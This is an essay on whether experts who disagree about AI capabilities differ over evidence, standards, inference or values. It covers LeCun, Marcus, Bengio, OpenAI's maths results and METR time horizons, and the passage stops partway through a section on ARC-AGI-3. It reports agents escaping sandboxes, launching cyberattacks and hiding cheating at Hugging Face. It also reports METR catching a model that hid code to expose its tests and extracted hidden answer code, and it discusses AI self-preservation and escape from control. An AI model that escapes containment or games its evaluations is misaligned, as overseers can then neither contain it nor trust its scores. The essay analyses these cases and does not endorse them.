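# Whether experts who disagree about AI capabilities disagree about facts or about framing

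## The two claims, and what would make their dispute factual

Researchers disagree in public about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is and how much harm it can do. They mostly disagree about large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and agents, which are LLMs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some experts call AI overhyped, meaning that it is less capable or less consequential than its promoters claim. Others call it dangerously capable, meaning that it can cause serious harm or help someone cause it.

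The two opinions often appear side by side, as if they were answers to one question. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) begins with a list of current claims, including both a bubble about to burst and a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses human abilities) that kills everyone. Three of the five experts who then answered the title question said no. This count doesn't show why the experts disagreed. They may know different things, or they may know the same things but mean different things by "risk".

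### What each side claims

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, is among the best-known sceptics. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs have very limited abilities and offer no viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He also presented a rival design of his own there. A month later in Seoul, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development, and that AI advances too gradually for one system to seize control suddenly (Park, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). That exception is large, because an agent that is good at software may also be good at breaking into computers.

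Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has a different complaint about hype, which concerns AI's effects and money. In an interview recounted in Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, he doubted that the companies buying AI chips can profit from them, and cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers as a sign that productivity has so far improved little. He does not deny that AI is dangerous. In September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that AI will exterminate humanity by 2030, but wrote that AI already does harm and that superintelligent machines will presumably come eventually. In October, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he warned that AI will cost human lives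 and that self-regulation by the companies is not enough.

Those who warn of danger also make several kinds of claims, and Bengio's include some about the present and some about the future. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that agents had already escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, all against instructions. In *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة* (an Arabic article whose title means "Refusing blind surrender to autonomous AI systems"), he predicted that such incidents will probably become more frequent and more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers remove the cause.

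Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hinton had earlier put it at 10–20% within three decades. When a television interviewer asked Hinton about Hubinger's shorter period in September 2026, he called the estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

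The experts are discussing at least four questions: what present systems can do, what future systems will be able to do, how AI will affect the economy and society, and how likely a catastrophe is. The main disagreement between the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* and the computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology" is about economic and social effects. Many of the experts' statements are compatible. Marcus's doubts about profits don't contradict Bengio's warnings, because AI could disappoint investors next year and still help someone make a weapon. Other statements do conflict. LeCun does not worry at all about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), while Hubinger puts the chance above one in ten.

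### Four ways to differ

Two experts who give opposite answers may differ in their evidence, their standards, their inferences or their values. The examples in the table concern a July 2026 incident in which agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Difference of | Meaning | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The two have seen different observations | One has read the agents' logs, the other only the headlines | Exchanging the observations |
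| Standard | They accept the same observations but use different yardsticks, or use a word differently | One compares the agents with older software, the other with a skilled human hacker | Agreeing on a yardstick, or dropping the word |
| Inference | They share observations and standards but give different probabilities to what nobody has observed | They expect different behaviour from next year's agents | More observations, or argument about how much each one proves |
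| Values | They share probabilities but weigh the outcomes differently | Both see a 1% chance of disaster, and only one thinks the medical benefits worth it | Perhaps only a compromise |

When people ask whether the AI dispute is about facts or framing, they usually use "framing" to mean a difference in standards. Those two categories leave out inference, which seems to account for much of what LeCun and Bengio say about Hugging Face. Neither denies that the agents left their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to keep a test separate from the outside world. LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed and that such incidents are "totally preventable".

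Bengio calls it a dangerous myth that the incidents are only a cybersecurity problem. He traces them to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal, so that it learns to repeat whatever got it there. He thinks the method probably also teaches models to cheat and deceive, and that pursuing a task can override the safety rules the company has trained into the model. He adds that none of the 1,200 agents alerted a human engineer. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio uses the researchers' term for such unintended behaviour, misalignment. He infers a fault in the training from the same event that leads LeCun to infer a fault in the containment.

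Neither man's public case rests on an observation the other lacks, and they could not find out what next year's agents will do by defining their terms better. Whether those agents prove dangerous is a question of fact in the sense that it will have an answer, but nobody knows the answer yet, and careful people can estimate it differently.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far apart they can end up. In terms of odds it reads:

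odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an incident is ten times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is not. Someone who began at even odds (1:1, or 50%) moves to 10:1, which is 10/11 or about 91%. Someone who began at 1% (1:99) moves to 10:99, which is 10/109 or about 9%. The gap between them widens from 49 percentage points to about 82, even though they saw the same incident, mean the same thing by "dangerous", agree on how strong the evidence is, and both calculated correctly.

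More evidence of the same strength would narrow the gap. After a second independent incident, the two probabilities would be about 99% and 50%, and after a third, 99.9% and 91%. Such a disagreement need not be permanent, but the evidence available at a given time can easily be too little to resolve it.

Experts can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If leaky sandboxes would lead to break-outs whatever the agents' training, as LeCun's remarks suggest, then the Hugging Face incident is about as likely either way, so the ratio is near 1 and nobody should change their estimate much. Of two people who both began at 50%, one who accepts this reading would stay at about 50%, while one who accepts the other reading would move to 91%.

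The line between inference and evidence is blurry. An expert's starting probability usually sums up what they have seen over a career, such as how earlier predictions about AI turned out. If experts could share everything they had seen, some differences of inference would probably turn out to be differences in past evidence.

### Banning the disputed word

Philosophers have a test for disagreements that are only about words. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and the onlookers argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees on who moved where. Chalmers calls a dispute over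 a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence.

Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" for finding out whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if reasonable people who came to agree on whether it is true would then agree on the original sentence too. If the parties find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was verbal. Chalmers allows an exception for very basic words such as "good", since people barred from using them may have no other way to state a real disagreement. He offers the method as a rule of thumb, not a definition.

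Arguments over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived may be disputes about what the term means. Prospect gives a typical definition, the ability to perform any cognitive task at least as well as the average human, and complains that proponents then leave out empathy and emotional intelligence. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label when people argue about what something "is". Let AGI-1 be average human performance on every cognitive task that someone can measure and grade, and let AGI-2 add empathy and emotional intelligence. An enthusiast and a critic might then agree that a system has reached AGI-1 but not AGI-2, which would end their argument over whether "AGI" has arrived.

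LeCun and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would still disagree if the word were banned. Alliancy notes that they differ about the technology itself as well as the risk. Part of that difference can be stated without the word, as whether an LLM could, with enough further training, learn to anticipate events in the physical world as well as a person does.

"Overhyped" covers more separate claims. *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), addresses six doubts separately: whether valuations are sustainable, whether models are improving or only getting better at tests, whether basic mistakes will limit them, whether this is one more hype cycle, whether the methods are reaching fundamental limits, and whether large effects are decades away. An expert could hold almost any combination of these doubts. Without the word "overhyped", Marcus can still say that productivity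 has hardly risen, and LeCun can still say that LLMs lead nowhere near human-like intelligence. Bengio could accept Marcus's claim and reject LeCun's.

Chalmers also describes the reverse case, in which a shared word hides a disagreement. "Dangerous" can do this. Marcus and Bengio both call AI dangerous, but Marcus sees no prospect of machines trying to take over the world soon, while Bengio told the Security Council that it faces an unprecedented threat.

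Many disputes are only partly verbal. LeCun says the Hugging Face agents did exactly what their developers asked, and Bengio says that agents acted against instructions. Much of that contradiction disappears once each says what he means, because an agent can pursue the task it was given while breaking the rules about how to pursue it. The remaining question is whether better sandboxes would be enough as agents improve, and clarifying terms won't settle it. The distinction matters because, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, if a dispute really is merely verbal, it seems right to declare it over.

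### Framing in the psychologist's sense

Psychologists use "framing" more narrowly. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same thing in different words. In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group of 152 chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programs, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under Program C, 400 people would die, and under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

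A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points because the second description gave the number of deaths instead of the number of survivors. In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise doesn't always prevent it.

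If the AI dispute were a framing effect in this sense, rewording the question should turn a sceptic into an alarmist. Framing seems unlikely to explain the dispute in general, since LeCun gave much the same answer to different questioners in Paris, New York and Seoul. The smaller claim that wording shifts the probabilities experts give in surveys may still be true.

Prospect's essayist uses the word in yet another way, arguing that the real reply to the extinction warnings concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities. On this view, the AI industry has set the terms of debate, and talk of extinction draws attention away from job losses and the power of technology companies. This objection is largely about values, specifically which harms deserve attention first. But the essayist also quotes Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, who warns against building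 regulation around "a future fantasy". Calling a scenario a fantasy gives it a very low probability, so probabilities are part of this dispute too.

### Asking for a bet

Once two experts agree on the wording of a claim, a simple working test is whether they would bet differently on the outcome. If they would, they assign it different probabilities, either because they have different evidence or because they reason differently from it. They can try to find out which by sharing what they know and stating their odds again. This should shrink a gap caused by different evidence, but one caused by different reasoning may remain. If their odds match from the start and they still argue, they are arguing about standards or values.

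Marcus denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers the period to about 2036. Someone could think extinction very unlikely before 2030 and still put it above 10% by 2036, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. To show that they disagree, each man would have to give a probability of extinction by the same date.

A bet between LeCun and Bengio on whether more agents will escape could be settled within months, but it might not divide them. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, so he may expect further escapes himself. A better bet is whether a lab's next generation of agents would still get out within a year if outside specialists rebuilt its sandboxes. LeCun would probably think this unlikely, since he considers the incidents wholly preventable. Bengio would probably give it a higher probability,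 because he thinks defences will never be perfect and people can always be persuaded, bribed or blackmailed. That makes the question a good candidate for a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute.

Bets work much less well for the outcomes that alarm people most, such as extinction, because nobody can collect on a correct prediction of it. Instead, the sceptic could pay first and the other party could repay more if humanity survives. If the sceptic pays $100 today, someone who puts extinction within ten years at 10% should be willing to promise up to about $111 in ten years, because a 90% chance of paying $111 costs about $100 on average. But the extra $11 amounts to roughly 1% a year, less than the ordinary interest on a loan, so the agreed terms would reflect the two parties' need for cash more than their beliefs.

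Survival would not settle much either. Someone who puts extinction at 10% gives survival a probability of 90%, and someone who puts it at 1% gives survival 99%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If a warning leads governments to act, they may also prevent the outcome it predicted, and the sceptic would then win the bet even if the risk was real. Hinton's estimate covers three decades, so the result would come too late to guide decisions about today's systems. Experts who disagree about distant outcomes therefore have to bet on nearer events, which is possible only if they agree on which events are signs of what is coming.

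## The view that the two sides have seen different evidence

People who argue about AI often have different AI systems in mind. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, argued that this accounts for much of the disagreement about what AI can do. If he is right, the disagreement is largely factual and should be fairly easy to resolve, because each side only needs to look at the systems the other has been using.

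### Karpathy's two groups

Karpathy says some people formed their opinion of AI from free or outdated products. They tried the free version of ChatGPT a year earlier, or watched videos of its voice mode failing at simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. They saw real failures of weak systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted Karpathy's post, pointed out that the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Someone who used it in April 2026 was therefore judging AI by a model about two years out of date.

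Paying for a better model doesn't necessarily correct the impression. A subscriber who mostly wants advice, web searches or help with writing will notice only modest progress, because the newest models have improved most at technical work.

Karpathy's other group pays for the newest agents and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* names OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as typical tools. These users have watched an agent reorganise a large program in an hour, or find a security flaw and exploit it, so they take the pace of progress and the threat of cyberattacks more seriously. Both groups accurately describe what they have seen, but they use "AI" to mean different things.

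Few people belong to the second group. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in June 2025 that only 3% of AI users paid for a subscription, according to Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*. The share has probably risen since. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that paid AI is much better. Two computer scientists gave Eadicicco conflicting opinions about how much a subscription matters. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saw no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into their free versions.

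If Landay is right, free users lag only some months behind, and their opinions should soon catch up as long as they try again. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2025 may still be repeating a judgement that was fair at the time.

### Why AI is strong at some hard tasks and weak at easy ones

Researchers call this pattern jagged capability, meaning that a system is very strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find easier. Karpathy offers two reasons for it.

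One reason is technical. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. To train a model to program, a company gives it a task and a set of automatic tests. If 5 of the model's 100 attempts pass, the training reinforces those 5, and nobody has to read the other 95. The company can repeat this across a huge number of tasks. It has no comparable test for whether an essay is moving or advice is wise, so it must rely on slower and less consistent judgements. In an earlier essay, which The Decoder summarises, Karpathy argued that AI will most readily automate tasks whose results can be verified, even if nobody can spell out how to do them.

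The other reason is commercial. Businesses pay well for programming and similar technical work, so AI companies put most of their effort there.

If this explanation is right, everyday mistakes are a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the attack either works or it doesn't, so a model could become very good at it while still giving poor advice about the car wash. Skill at programming also doesn't show that AI can do other jobs well. Landay told Eadicicco that programming suits AI because a machine can test the code, and that many people's jobs do not have this structure.

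Mathematics is also relatively easy to check, and an early success there shows what kind of ability the training produces. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* says the model combined known ideas from several fields but introduced no new technique. The article says AI's advantages are that it knows a wide range of past work and will try tedious approaches that will probably fail.

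### Results from models that outsiders cannot use

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and sometimes offer them only to selected users at first. Until the general release, employees and invited testers can make observations that other people can't, even those with the most expensive subscription.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten open mathematical problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at the prices of Sol, a model it already sold. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that Astra had failed at other major problems, but the company did not list them. Marcus complained in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*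 that this was "a numerator without a denominator". Ten successes in 20 attempts would mean that Astra solves half of such problems, while ten in 1,000 would mean that it solves 1%, perhaps because those ten happened to suit it. OpenAI's staff knew which was closer to the truth, but Marcus could not tell from what the company had disclosed.

Access to Astra was less of an advantage than it first seemed. Within a day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had reproduced about half of the results, as best he could, with Fable, which was already public. Marcus took this as a sign that Astra might be only a modest advance. Mowshowitz concluded that the public models had been able to do such work all along and nobody had tried them on it. Alpöge had the advantage of knowing which problems to try. But if Mowshowitz is right, people can lack evidence about what a model can do even when they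 are free to use it.

The next release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, presented them as the work of another internal model, which the company had still not released. OpenAI estimated that each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service.

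This time we know how many problems OpenAI gave the model, about 4,000. If each of the 372 groups of manuscripts answers one problem, the model's claimed successes, full or partial, cover about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the groups present a claimed full solution, which would be about 6% of all the problems. It also notes that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

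### What outsiders have been able to check

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, and for some of the manuscripts a computer can do most of the checking. OpenAI supplied versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

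A valid Lean proof shows the formal statement is true, but somebody still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from the October release. One manuscript's theorem applies only to two-dimensional objects of a certain kind, but the Lean version leaves out that condition, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. A Cambridge team found a larger mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean code did not correspond to the written argument. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, nevertheless thinks the code solves the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

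The results without Lean proofs are less secure. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Mowshowitz writes in a later post, *New Math from OpenAI*, that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

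Checking goes slowly because few people can read this material. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and found a Lean proof for only one (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Xie catalogued the ideas in 38 of the 372 groups in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), but relied on AI for the initial reading and did not certify the proofs. In late November, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof made his work simpler, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it (72news.ru's *FT: Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article).

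The manuscript most thoroughly checked by outsiders is the one on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker result, that none has real part above 7/8, for the zeta function and a family of related functions. Leech and colleagues report that somebody outside OpenAI has rechecked the Lean proof. They also note that its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the informal claim.

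Then on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They took the statement of the hypothesis from the library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files, and several separately written programs checked the proof. None of this required access to Claude. The full hypothesis implies the 7/8 result for the zeta function, so the proof also confirms that part of OpenAI's claim, though not the part about the related functions.

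A later OpenAI result shows how publication can end a difference in the evidence experts have seen. On 26 October the company announced progress on the mathematics of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. At first it showed the proof only to a committee of five physicists, so other experts had good reason to suspend judgement. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, which let experts elsewhere check the result. They still could not check the written reasoning. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished, and the committee did not claim to understand it fully.

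But checked proofs provide little evidence of how reliably a model succeeds when someone repeats or varies the task. To measure that, outsiders would have to run the model on problems they choose. They would also have to test it on other kinds of work to see whether it is as strong there. OpenAI can do both, so its staff still have evidence about the model that its critics lack.

### What Field's survey found

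If experts disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence, those who know more should hold different opinions from those who know less, and giving people the missing information should change their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested a version of this. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They reported how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

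The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and they thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety. Of the respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival.

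Field concludes that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain some of the scepticism. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field nevertheless calls the link between familiarity and concern strong. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety.

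Part of the pattern may also come from a few safety specialists, who both know the terms and worry about the risks. Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey. Only seven seem to have answered, since each of their nine average scores matches a whole number of sevenths.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and the reading took only a few minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest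 effect. Still, it does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds once they heard the argument.

The survey doesn't test Karpathy's claim directly, because it covered which ideas people knew, not which AI systems they used, and it predates the agents of 2026. A better test would be to give sceptics and worried experts the same frontier agent for a few months, and ask both groups for their probabilities before and after.

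### Specialists who have seen the same things

If Karpathy's explanation is right, people who use the best systems heavily should mostly agree. Some agreement among them would prove little, because people impressed by AI are more likely to keep paying for it. Heavy use also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up.

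People who work closely with AI still disagree about it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", build and run evaluations of AI agents themselves, so their views are unlikely to come from using only a free chatbot. The Center for AI Safety, which published a well-known statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, also took part in research that sceptics cite. Eadicicco reports that in 2025 the center's researchers and the company Scale AI gave leading models real work assignments, such as visualising data and coding video games, and got flawed results.

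Some sceptics even accept Karpathy's account of where AI is strong. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, and published comments by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport compared OpenAI to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because its most impressive results come from the few areas that suit its methods. Karpathy explains jagged capability in much the same way, but he stresses how fast AI is improving in those areas, while Newport stresses how few they are. LeCun also exempts from his criticism mathematics and software, two of the fields where Karpathy sees the most progress.

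Unequal evidence therefore probably explains much of public opinion, and the offhand remarks of experts who rarely use the newest systems for technical work. It explains much less of the disagreement among people who follow AI closely. They still disagree, for example, about whether progress will spread from tasks that a computer can check to those that it can't. The Decoder mentions rumours in 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", which would let reinforcement learning work in every field, but no such product had appeared by April 2026. A working one would greatly widen the range of tasks that Newport compares to the area under a streetlight. Without one, he and Karpathy are extrapolating from much the same results.

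Mathematicians have reacted just as differently to the October manuscripts, which all of them can download. According to Infobae, Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day they were published the start of a new era for mathematics, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage. Douglas seems to have been judging the results, and Bauerschmidt the writing.

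## The view that the same results are judged by different standards

Douglas and Bauerschmidt may both be right, since a manuscript can contain an important result and still be badly written. Much of the disagreement about AI capabilities could likewise come from different standards, in which case it should end once each side states the standard it is using. Test scores are useful for checking this because the organisations that publish them usually explain their methods, and some have published two or three very different scores for the same model.

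### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most cited measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

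METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times for a task, it uses expert estimates.

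An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In a simplified form, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × ln(H / t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

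The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, but it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

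### How the success rate changes the headline

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. Commentators could therefore use the same results to write that AI can do two days' work or a morning's, depending on which success rate they chose.

The horizon shrinks further under stricter standards. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the two published values imply a k of about 0.84, and the curve passes through 90% at about 70 minutes and 99% at about 4 minutes. The 90% and 99% figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

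The success rate a system needs depends on its use. A company that wants to hand over its bookkeeping without checking it needs a rate close to 99%. Someone trying to break into a computer network can run an agent many times and needs only one attempt to work. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, as GPT-5's repeated failures on the same tasks show, but retrying still helps an attacker much more than it helps the company. A sceptic who thinks about employers and a worried expert who thinks about attackers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same curve without either being wrong, and they have nothing left to dispute about the curve once they say which success rate they need.

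Experts could still dispute how accurate METR's estimates are. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few that could establish its upper limit. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects to the measurements of how long the tasks take humans, which he says come from a very small and biased sample.

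An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that such errors affect the hours much more than the trend. It allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that doubled every human time, for example, would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which could distort the growth rate too. Still, the claim that horizons are growing fast has firmer support than any particular number of hours.

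METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that with the new collection, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

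### Whether cheating counts as success

A score also depends on what the tester accepts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

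METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts were the same. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

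For the question of hype, it seems right to count cheating as failure, because a customer who pays for a working program gets nothing useful from an agent that tricks the tests. Someone worried about danger may point out that breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a worrying ability, which is true but doesn't support the figure of 270 hours. A model that steals the answer to a very long task has shown that it can get past the test's defences, which may have been quite easy, but not that it can do the task.

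Agreeing on a rule would therefore settle which number to publish, but it would not show what Sol can do. This part of the dispute comes from missing evidence, because METR would need to see Sol attempt the long tasks without cheating, and on several of the most informative ones, Sol cheated in every attempt METR had. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. OpenAI had to approve the report before METR published it, though METR says the company's review did not change the report's conclusions.

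### Two set-ups for the same puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. People can solve all the games. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people need.

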